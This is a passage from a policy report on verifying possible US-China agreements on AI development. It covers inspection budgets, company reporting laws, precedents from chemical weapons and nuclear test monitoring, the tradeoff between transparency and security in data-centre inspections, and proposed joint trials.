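The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that one technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people and no computing. The institute thinks the centre needs $84 million a year to do the work it already has under the administration's AI Action Plan. That sum does not cover inspecting foreign data centres or escorting foreign inspectors.

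Suppose that the United States and China each declared 50 data centres, and that each country could send a team of ten to each of the other's sites four times a year. If a team managed one visit every two weeks, including travel and reports, each country would need eight teams, or 80 inspectors, to make its 200 visits. It would need about 80 more people to escort the other side's inspectors, and the 160 together would cost $56 million a year. Permanent monitors, intelligence analysts and the staff who keep the inventory would be extra.

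This is much less than a large data centre costs, but it is more than five times CAISI's annual budget. The White House asked Congress to give CAISI $27 million for 2027. A bill in the House of Representatives would authorise $20 million, and a draft bill would authorise $100 million but has little chance of passing soon.

An agency could spend less on analysts by using AI to compare declarations, images and sales records, but little public research shows how well that would work. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, July 2026) screened 79,954 papers for tests of AI in foreign policy work such as negotiation, crisis response and decisions about force, and found 12. Five tested models on real-world foreign policy questions, and seven used games such as Diplomacy.

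The paper examines how governments use AI in their own decisions, so it does not measure how well anyone can check a rival's AI. But one task it proposes for testing is tracking whether states are complying with agreements. A useful test would check whether the software cites its evidence correctly, handles contradictory sources and passes doubtful cases to a person. The search covered mostly titles and abstracts, and governments may have run secret tests, so the count of 12 is probably too low. Governments would still be unwise to use such software to accuse one another of cheating before somebody has tested it on cases with known answers.

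### Why the law has to reach companies

Suppose the United States promises to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP, and a company in Iowa starts one without telling the government. The government has broken its promise without knowing it. If China asks about the site, American officials can only ask the company, which may refuse to answer. To China, this would look the same as the American government hiding its own project.

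The American government can coerce AI companies. In 2026 it used export controls to block two Anthropic models. Winter and Bullock also describe a dispute in which the Department of War punished Anthropic for positions it took in contract negotiations. Such powers can stop a company from selling a product, but they don't produce a list of its chips or give a foreign inspector the right to see them. These powers are also easy to abuse, which makes companies less willing to hand over information voluntarily.

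Existing and proposed laws cover parts of the problem:

| Measure | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal reporting rule | Tell the Commerce Department about large training runs, clusters, safety tests and security | Proposed in 2024, then abandoned |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
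| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Have an independent audit every year | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Document models and let the Commission evaluate them | Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor | Voluntary, due by 31 December 2026 |

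The abandoned federal rule came closest to what a treaty would need. It would have covered training runs above 10^26 FLOP and clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in three days, so a national inventory would need a much lower threshold. The burden on companies would have been slight. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Some conservatives disputed the rule's legal basis, a 1950 law on defence production, and the government dropped the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

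The state laws mostly require companies to publish information. That helps outside researchers, but no company will publish the location of all its chips or its security arrangements. Winter and Bullock therefore want companies to report confidentially to a federal agency as well, partly because states can't handle such secrets safely. A treaty would need confidential reports, since a declaration to China would contain information that neither government wanted to share with anyone else.

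The Illinois law will require large developers to have an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). The White House Accord, which Trump and company leaders signed in September 2026, has an earlier deadline. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026). The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what those auditors must check.

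An auditor normally checks whether a company's safety policy is adequate and whether the company follows it. A foreign government would care more about how many chips the company has and what they have been computing. The law could require the same auditor to check this too, and the auditor would already have the contracts and security clearances. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so a rival government would want at least the right to reject one, and probably the right to send its own inspectors.

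### Getting inspectors into private buildings

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best legal model, because chemical plants, like data centres, are mostly private and do mostly ordinary work. Article VII requires each member state to apply the convention's bans to everyone on its territory and to designate a national authority to deal with other members and the international inspectorate in The Hague.

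In the United States the State Department is the national authority, and the Commerce Department handles industry. Companies that make or use listed chemicals above set quantities must file declarations. When international inspectors come to a commercial plant, American officials go with them. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 gives the government a way in if the owner objects:

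- For a routine inspection, officials first ask for consent. If the owner refuses, they can get an administrative warrant from a judge, which does not require evidence of a crime.
- For a challenge inspection, which another state demands because it suspects a violation, officials also ask first. If the owner refuses, they need a warrant based on probable cause.

Once inspectors have a warrant, refusing them entry is illegal. The law provides for warrants because the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that even workplace safety inspectors need one if the owner turns them away.

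An AI law could copy most of this, with thresholds for chips instead of chemicals. The challenge inspections would cause the most trouble. A rival might suspect a building because of satellite images and secret intelligence, but may not want to show the intelligence to an American judge. If the judge found the images alone insufficient, the United States would have to refuse an inspection it had promised to allow. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing on what evidence a request must contain and writing the same standard into domestic law.

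Consent is also more complicated in a data centre, where one company may own the building, another the chips and a third the model running on them. A law could require cloud companies to put inspection rights in their contracts, so that a customer couldn't block a visit by claiming to own the data. Managed access rules would separately determine how much the inspectors may see once inside.

The 1998 law also shows how a legislature can weaken a treaty. It lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the convention doesn't contain. If Congress put the same exception in an AI law, China would surely insist on one too, and either government could then keep inspectors out of its most important sites. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether a president would have used the exception.

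### Protecting people who report violations

Whistleblowers need legal protection before they need rewards, because an engineer who reports a secret cluster could otherwise be fired or sued. California's SB 53 protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a technician who noticed 5,000 unrecorded chips in a storage hall.

California's general labour law is broader and protects employees who report any violation of the law. If Congress made it illegal to run an undeclared cluster, that technician would be protected for reporting a crime. A law implementing a treaty would therefore also strengthen whistleblower protection, at least in California, where most of the leading American developers are. Europe has a similar gap. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but not those who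 report a danger that breaks no EU law.

A bill in the US Senate, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report "substantial and specific" dangers, even if nobody had broken a law. Like most such laws, it would protect people who told their own government. That doesn't help if the government is the one cheating, and an American who took the same information to Chinese inspectors might go to prison for espionage. A treaty could name an international office that employees of either side may lawfully contact. The US and Chinese governments would both dislike this, but without such an office, whistleblowers are much better at exposing companies that deceive their own government than at exposing a government that deceives the other side.

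### National inspectors or an international body

The INF Treaty used national inspectors, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use international ones. Even with international inspectors, each country needs its own staff to escort them, keep the inventory and answer questions.

Two governments can start quickly with national inspectors because they don't have to wait for anyone else. National inspectors can also use their own country's secret intelligence to decide where to look. But a company that admits Chinese inspectors can be sure that everything they notice will reach Beijing. An international team would be less alarming, although states often lend staff to such teams, and some of them may still report home. The United Nations commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s depended on linguists, weapons experts and surveillance flights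 from the United States. Reports in 1999 that American intelligence had used the commission to spy on Iraq's leaders badly damaged the commission's reputation.

Smaller states gain the most from an international body. At the Institute for Progress's rate, a group of 40 specialists would cost $14 million a year. Few small countries would pay that alone, and many couldn't find 40 suitable people. Ten countries could each send four specialists and pay $1.4 million a year. They would get evidence that didn't come from Washington or Beijing, which matters to a government deciding whether to believe an accusation from either. An intermediate option is for one country to lead a team that others join. In 1996, for example, an American colonel led a team that included an Irish officer in an inspection of an artillery unit in Bosnia.

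The IAEA, an established inspectorate, checks nuclear material in roughly 180 countries with modest resources. In the early 2020s, its inspection work had a regular budget of around €150 million a year, about twice that of the UK's AI institute. Its inspectors compare a state's records with the material on site. Between visits, they rely on cameras and seals that reveal tampering. They also take dust samples, which can show that someone has enriched uranium in a room even after the equipment is gone.

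An AI inspectorate could use accounts, cameras and seals in much the same way, but training a model leaves no telltale dust in the room, so inspectors would have to rely more on records made during the training.

The IAEA's history also shows that a good inspectorate can miss a secret programme. Before 1991 its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order, while Iraq was working on a bomb in places they had no right to enter. In response, the agency drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access, but signing it is voluntary. An international AI body with access only to declared data centres could miss undeclared ones in the same way, and it would rely on national intelligence agencies for tips about where else to look.

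It seems better for an agreement between the United States and China to begin with national inspectors while an international body develops alongside them. Neither government is likely to rely on a new organisation's judgement for its security, and each could train its own staff during negotiations. The strongest reason to start the international body early is that other countries will eventually have large AI clusters too, and a treaty between two states would not cover them.

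On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year". A year might be enough to agree on a text, but inspection rules could take much longer. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its members did not settle the standard rules for inspecting countries that had renounced nuclear weapons until the early 1970s.

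## Admitting inspectors without exposing secrets

A warrant lets inspectors into a data centre, but the host government still has to decide what they may see. The information that proves a state is keeping its promise can also show a rival where the state is weak. Researchers call this the transparency-security tradeoff.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow him. Later reports that the United States had spied through the UN commission suggest the fear was reasonable. Because of Iraq's obstruction, the inspections never went far enough to reassure Washington, which contributed to the American invasion of 2003.

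### How much access is too much

Coe and Vaynman model one state that might arm and another that checks on it. An agreement with inspections has to meet two conditions:

- The verifier must see enough to make secret cheating a bad bet.
- The verifier must not learn so much that it would do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it knows.

The first condition sets a minimum level of access and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection system will work, even if both governments want an agreement.

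Gan's model of a mutual pause can illustrate this. In that model, a pause is worth 2.5 to each state, an open race is worth 1.0, and a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Suppose that access giving a detection chance of *d* also teaches the verifier things that would add 3*d* to its payoff in a race, while the host's payoffs stay the same. (The 3 is invented.) The verifier would get 1.0 + 3*d* by walking out and racing, so it has no reason to walk out as long as

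1.0 + 3*d* ≤ 2.5,

which means a detection chance of at most 50%. The two governments could settle on any level of access that gave a detection chance between 32% and 50%. If the same access leaked twice as much, the maximum would fall to 25% and they could not agree on anything.

Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspections leaked nothing useful, states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. They would add monitoring until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This is too optimistic for AI, because the model assumes that monitoring costs nothing and never produces a false alarm. But the result suggests that distrust alone does not prevent agreements.

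Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted them because inspectors might discover how weak its own forces were. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. Coe and Vaynman found the same tradeoff between verifying an agreement and exposing military secrets in the Cold War. The arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. Some of those states might have raced anyway, so the tradeoff may not explain all of that arming.

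Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a related objection, that the technical problem matters only if both sides are open to a deal. Other scholars mostly blame domestic politics for the lack of agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because the inspections that would satisfy them would expose too much. This is plausible for governments that want a limit, but a government that expects to win the race has no reason to sign even if inspections would expose no secrets.

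### What a shared data centre gives away

The severity of the tradeoff depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe technologies by their distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely and deeply both the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. They argue that states need either better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to limit a technology whose military and civilian uses look alike.

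Daley illustrates this with two of Vaynman and Volpe's examples. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

A shared AI data centre is more like the fermenter. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 chips in one building. Some train a chatbot, others choose advertisements, and the air force rents a few thousand to analyse satellite images. Because the chips are identical, distinguishability is low, and an inspector has to look closely at the work to rule out a forbidden training run. But integration is also high. Most of the work belongs to customers whom the agreement doesn't cover, which limits how much access the inspector can be given.

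Each kind of evidence can tell a rival more than whether the host is complying:

| Evidence | Purpose | What a rival might also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Limit the size of a hidden project | Total capacity, and how much the state could redirect in a crisis |
| Plan of the connections between chips | Confirm that no cable bypasses the monitors | Bottlenecks, and where sabotage would do most damage |
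| Power records | Estimate total work | When a laboratory trains its models, and how often equipment fails |
| Network records | Check which jobs ran | Which customers are military, and how a developer divides up its training |
| Code, data and saved models | Repeat part of the work | Research methods, and the model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) |
| Staff interviews | Find inconsistent accounts | Who the key engineers are |

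A record that looks harmless can be dangerous. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) cites an investigation which found that presidential bodyguards who logged their runs on the fitness app Strava had revealed the movements of heads of state. Similarly, a weekly report that a data centre had complied might let a rival work out a laboratory's training schedule.

Evidence that protects a host's secrets may also leave room for cheating. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much computation a host could hide from a verifier that monitors its power use. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the readings set no useful limit. A cheat who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions they considered, but these included letting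 the verifier repeat the declared work, which means the host must let somebody else run its code. If those results held for a site with 30,000 chips, 41% would be the work of 12,300 chips and 5.9% the work of 1,770.

The security risk of admitting inspectors also depends on what a rival already knows. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspection does no harm to the host's security if intelligence agencies have already found everything the inspection might accidentally reveal. Coe and Vaynman similarly expect inspections to be less risky for a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites. The United States fits that description better than China does, and much about its large data centres is already public. China would therefore probably find it harder to declare its sites. American companies might worry more about their code.

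### Where to build and what to prove

Secrets are easiest to protect before a data centre is built. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. If the air force in the example used a separate building, inspectors could examine the commercial one without coming near the air force's work.

Separation leaves open whether the agreement covers the air force's building. If the building is exempt, it is the obvious place to cheat, and a rival will at least want to limit the number of chips inside. If it is covered, the air force will worry that inspectors are learning where to direct an attack. Harack and colleagues suggest researching data centres housed in containers, which the armed forces could move to undisclosed locations while monitoring continued.

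The two governments should then agree on exactly what the host will prove. This should be a claim that is either true or false, such as that a training run used less than 10^26 FLOP, rather than an open-ended request to "explain this training run." Ideally, the verifier would learn whether the claim is true and nothing else about the hidden data. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.

Zero-knowledge proofs are hard to apply when someone has to test the secret thing itself. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a company that makes claims about a secret molecule. An independent laboratory needs a sample to check the claims, but it could analyse the sample to discover the molecule's structure. A verifier who repeats part of a training run has the same problem, because the machines must run the real code. Cankaya plans to use protected recomputation for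 now and switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

Even a perfect proof reveals whatever can be inferred from the claim it proves. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that if only one possible system fits the published claim, anyone who can check the proof could in principle reconstruct that system. Repeated questions can also reveal secrets. If the verifier can ask whether a run exceeded a threshold, and choose a new threshold each time, each answer can halve the range of possible sizes, so ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of the original. The agreement therefore has to fix the threshold, or at least limit how many questions the verifier may ask.

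### What inspectors see inside

Managed access is inspection under negotiated limits that let the host protect unrelated secrets. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns in another way. Governments have applied these rules far more often in practice exercises than in real inspections.

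Random selection would work well in a data centre. Suppose 50 of a building's 1,000 racks contain undeclared chips. Inspectors who opened 59 racks at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 50, and the host could keep the other 941 closed. The host could also turn off screens and cover labels that identify customers. The inspectors would have to choose the racks on the day of the visit, or the host could prepare those racks in advance.

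Treaties also limit how much a host may hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* borrows a rule from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which forbade each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of verification. Such a rule would let a host cover a rack but not jam a satellite photographing the building.

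Human inspectors are a particular problem because they remember what they see. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that both sides can examine a program in full and confirm that it records only what the job requires, but cannot do the same with a person. Uppsala University (2026) reports that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as much as inspectors sent by one party to another. It suggests relying mainly on continuous monitoring for AI, with visits as a backstop. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, found that the best predictor of the type of inspection was whether an arrangement involved two states or many. Two rivals that relied on remote monitoring from the start would therefore depart from the usual pattern.

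The radiation detector used under the INF Treaty is a good model for an instrument that reveals little beyond what inspectors need to check. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, so inspectors could not tell the missiles apart by that stage alone. But the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, which produced different neutron patterns that inspectors could measure from outside the missile's canister. They learned which missile was inside without examining its guidance system or the design of its warheads. Fujimoto and Benz add that the method minimized disruption.

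AI has no such physical signature. The nearest equivalent is probably a hash, but a matching hash only identifies a file, and someone still has to judge whether the agreement allows that file. Coe and Vaynman compared two rounds of the INF Treaty negotiations and found that the governments accepted inspections once they came to see the tradeoff as mild, so the detector alone doesn't explain the treaty.

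Both sides need to examine any instrument before they rely on it. The host will suspect a hidden transmitter, and the verifier will suspect that the host has altered the readings. They could build several identical devices, let the host choose which one to install, and let the verifier take another apart.

This is harder when the instrument is a test of an AI model, because the verifier has secrets too. A test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Harack and colleagues recommend that both sides be able to inspect the system that runs the tests while the questions stay secret. The host could then confirm that the system reports only a pass or a fail. It would still have to trust that the questions were about weapons and not, say, the developer's research methods, and a long series of passes and fails could reveal a lot. Researchers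 would need to find ways to show that a secret test measures only what its owner claims.

### What leaves the building and how long it lasts

A host can also hand over its data late or in less detail. Delay protects current information, such as how many chips are idle this week, but it leaves the verifier less time to respond. If records arrived 30 days late, the verifier would lose about half of its warning of the 58-day secret run in the earlier example. If the cheat used 8-bit numbers and finished in 29 days, the verifier would lose all of it.

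Monthly totals hide which laboratory was busy and when, but they can also hide violations. At 40% of their peak speed, a million H100s perform about 10^27 FLOP in 30 days. An undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP would be 1% of that total, which is too small to notice if the measurements are off by a few per cent. At a single site with 30,000 chips, the same run would be about a third of the monthly total, so it makes sense to total each site's data over time before combining sites.

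Totals are also easier to falsify than detailed records. Baker and colleagues warn that a host could claim to have run a job more times than it did, or submit code containing calculations that it never performed. Either would let the host hide secret work within the reported total. A verifier who accepts totals should keep the right to ask for the detailed records behind a few of them, chosen at random.

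Limits on how long a verifier keeps data matter because a rival's software will improve. Daley argues that a host has to consider what someone could infer from stored data with future systems as well as current ones. Deleting the data after each check reduces this risk, but old records can help find violations that today's tests miss. The system of Cankaya and colleagues avoids much of this conflict because the verifier holds only hashes, and the host can keep the files in a protected facility for later tests.

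People who work in that facility could later reveal what they remember. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests employing staff who have limited contact with the outside world and restricting how much information can leave the building. These measures require less research than more secure chips but more political will, because both governments would have to accept some of their experts living under close supervision.

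### Why better analysis may lead states to disclose less

Better technology may ease the tradeoff, since satellites and software can find violations without anyone entering a building, but Daley's *Proving the Negative* argues that it could also make the tradeoff worse. Software that detects a forbidden training run from power records might also reveal a laboratory's training schedule. Even a narrow report, combined with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, could show when a state is preparing something important.

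A host that fears exposing its secrets will hand over less data, which leaves the verifier less certain. Better analysis software may recover some of that certainty, but it also makes the host more nervous about the data it still shares. Politicians on the verifier's side can point to the remaining doubt and demand more intrusive access, which confirms the host's fear.

Whether this happens depends on which improves faster, detection or spying. In the illustration based on Gan's model, each unit of detection leaked 3 units of advantage, and the highest acceptable detection chance was 50%. Suppose new software makes the same records 1.5 times as useful for catching violations and twice as useful for learning secrets. Each unit of detection then leaks 4 units of advantage, and the maximum falls to 37.5%, still above the 32% needed for deterrence. If the software instead makes the records three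 times as useful for learning secrets, the maximum falls to 25% and the agreement is no longer possible. If detection improves faster than spying, better software makes agreement easier. Daley gives no measurements to show which is more likely.

The best evidence that AI can uncover unstated secrets comes from research on AI personal assistants. *InferPriv* (2026) tested five models that knew private facts about their users. Recipients of the assistants' messages could often infer those facts even when the assistant had not disclosed them. On average, the rate of leakage by inference was 16.8 percentage points higher than that of direct disclosure. In one set of tests, telling the assistant to protect privacy reduced direct disclosure to zero, but leakage by inference remained between 21% and 25%. These percentages don't carry over to treaties, because a data centre's compliance report would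 contain far less than a personal message, but they show that removing a secret from a document may not be enough to protect it.

Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a system that proved compliance and revealed nothing else would remove the tradeoff between inspection and secrecy, and that confidential computing or network recording, together with a neutral data centre, could come close to this. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely today, but warns against assuming that current confidential computing would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

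Daley also cites recent work that measured how much information six limited verification tasks leaked and found ways to reduce the leakage. This work is more relevant than the tests of personal assistants because it concerns verification itself. But it doesn't show that a whole inspection system could resist a state that combined many answers with intelligence from its own sources. Daley wants any such system to be "filterable", meaning that the host can confirm what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He regards it as unproven that this can work against a state.

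Harack and Daley are partly discussing different secrets. Privacy-preserving computation could protect code, training data and model weights, if it withstands attack. It does much less to hide the number of chips in a building, the power they draw or the dates on which the host asks for a check. Daley expects a rival to draw conclusions from these facts, and satellites and spies would reveal some of them even without an agreement. A government that assumes its rival has already found its large data centres gives up little by declaring them, so it can concede their locations early and bargain harder over the code.

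## Testing the arrangements with the other side before a treaty

Two governments can test inspections before either agrees to limit anything. A test commits them only to the test itself, so a leader who isn't ready to sign a treaty can still approve a test. It also produces numbers that negotiators would otherwise have to guess. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement needs a level of access that reveals enough cheating without exposing too much else. Nobody has measured how much cheating inspections would reveal, or how much else they would expose, at a large data centre with a rival government taking part, and each side would distrust figures the other had produced alone.

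### Twenty years of seismology

The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, and governments made little progress on adding them for years afterwards. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, made up mainly of government seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. Their job was to design a worldwide network for detecting underground explosions, not to decide whether to ban them. This narrow task helped the group keep working after talks on a complete ban broke down in 1980.

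The group ran three large trials. In 1984, stations in more than 30 countries spent two months exchanging simple measurements, such as when a tremor arrived and how strong it was, over a network built for weather reports. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings, which went to data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Reconciling the results of four centres was cumbersome, so the group redesigned the system around one. The third trial, which tested that design, began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty's seismic network largely follows the group's design.

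The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Its monitoring network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The seismologists had a workable design ready when governments finally wanted a ban, though the end of the Cold War was probably a bigger reason governments wanted one than the seismologists' work.

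### Two explosions in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of probably breaking the limit. The dispute was partly about rock. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion with a formula like this one:

magnitude = *a* + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

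The value of *a* depends on local geology. It is higher at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than in Nevada because the rock there carries seismic waves better. An analyst who used a value 0.3 too low would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal explosion of 100 kilotons would then look like an illegal one of about 250 kilotons.

The United States preferred to measure the yield of a nuclear test with a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield without relying on distant seismometers. But this method requires foreigners at the test site, and the Soviet Union preferred seismology. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two governments tried both methods on an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988 and a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. *Back to the Future* (Mayhew,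 2021) calls the experiment a success and the first concrete case of official cooperation between the two countries' laboratories on verifying a nuclear treaty.

The experiment showed that each side could take its own equipment to the other's test site and get a usable reading. It also gave seismologists an explosion at each site whose size they knew from another method. In 1990 the governments signed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the 1974 treaty entered into force that December. But one explosion per site is little data for calibrating a formula, and because both hosts were cooperating, the experiment did not test whether either side could catch a state that was hiding something.

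### Why AI can't wait as long

Results about AI hardware go out of date much faster than the seismologists' early results, which stayed useful because the rock under Kazakhstan did not change between 1976 and 1995. Epoch AI's figures for Google's Omaha site imply that computing capacity per megawatt will rise by a factor of 2.7 by the third quarter of 2028, so an inspector who kept using today's ratio would be badly wrong in less than two years. In Gan's model, the time available for catching a cheat also shrinks as the stock of chips grows.

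Seismologists also had the advantage of thousands of earthquakes a year to practise on. AI inspectors can't rely on forbidden training runs happening regularly, so they will have to stage their own.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* attributes this mainly to staffing, since the delegates were diplomats and security officials from bodies with little technical capacity and no authority over advanced models.

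Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. During the summit, Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Malay Mail, 2026).

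Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's bulletin *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and also said it would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

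Describing the agenda on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not cover who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

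The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, in addition to the understanding on military AI, agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no separate session of the AI dialogue, and it remains unclear whether officials held the November round. Trump told NBC that both sides wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

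None of these commitments, as the governments have described them, includes a way to check the other side. The incident channel depends on each state reporting its own problems. Exchanging testing methods comes closest, because two governments that tested models the same way could compare results. But learning how a rival tests its models doesn't show whether it tested a particular one.

Experts disagree about whether the dialogue should go further. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to use it to prepare verification measures. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a modest exchange of technical practices to arms-control negotiations. Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a similar case for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country advances separately, because binding, enforceable agreements are probably out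 of reach for now. Joint trials could be part of a technical exchange without settling this disagreement, and their results would still be useful if the politics changed.

### Research that rivals can share

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on how the US and China might verify AI commitments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation between states and discuss how to turn broad aims into specific, checkable claims. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the methods described earlier in this report, inspecting a company's records would count as oversight, a cryptographic demonstration that a run stayed below a threshold as proof, and recording devices on a data centre's cables as infrastructure.

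The paper also considers how the two countries could develop such tools so that both trust them. A tool that only one side has designed is likely to fail politically even if it works. Shih and colleagues say that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing, as well as contact with governments and industry. Their paper is not a government proposal, but a joint paper is a real change because the organisers of the Berkeley workshop had found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification for AI treaties. Another Chinese scholar, Dong, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* for tamper-evident records of what a model did and for cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about its weights or data.

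Some kinds of joint research are riskier than others. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked whether cooperation in four areas would advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. They judged verification methods and shared protocols easier to work on together than shared infrastructure or model evaluations. A method for measuring the compute used in a training run probably doesn't help anyone build a better model. But shared computers could run harmful projects as well as safety research, and testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons could reveal secrets about them.

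Verification research also has risks, since a rival could hide a backdoor in a jointly built device and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. They also note that some devices could work without detailed knowledge of the chips they monitor, so neither side would have to hand over its chip designs. Their study compares risks and doesn't estimate how much each kind of cooperation would achieve. Siddiqui and Mindermann worked on both papers, so the papers are not fully independent support for verification research.

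### Five trials

Governments could start with trials that expose very little and move on to more revealing ones as they learn. This sequence combines ideas from the proposals above with Cold War practice.

| Trial | What each side learns | What it risks | Sign that the trial is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Whether a warning quickly reaches someone who can act | Revealing a weakness in its own models | A government learns of a serious incident from the news |
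| Exchanged definitions | Whether both would apply a rule to the same cases | Accepting wording that favours the rival | The sides agree on the words but classify the same cases differently |
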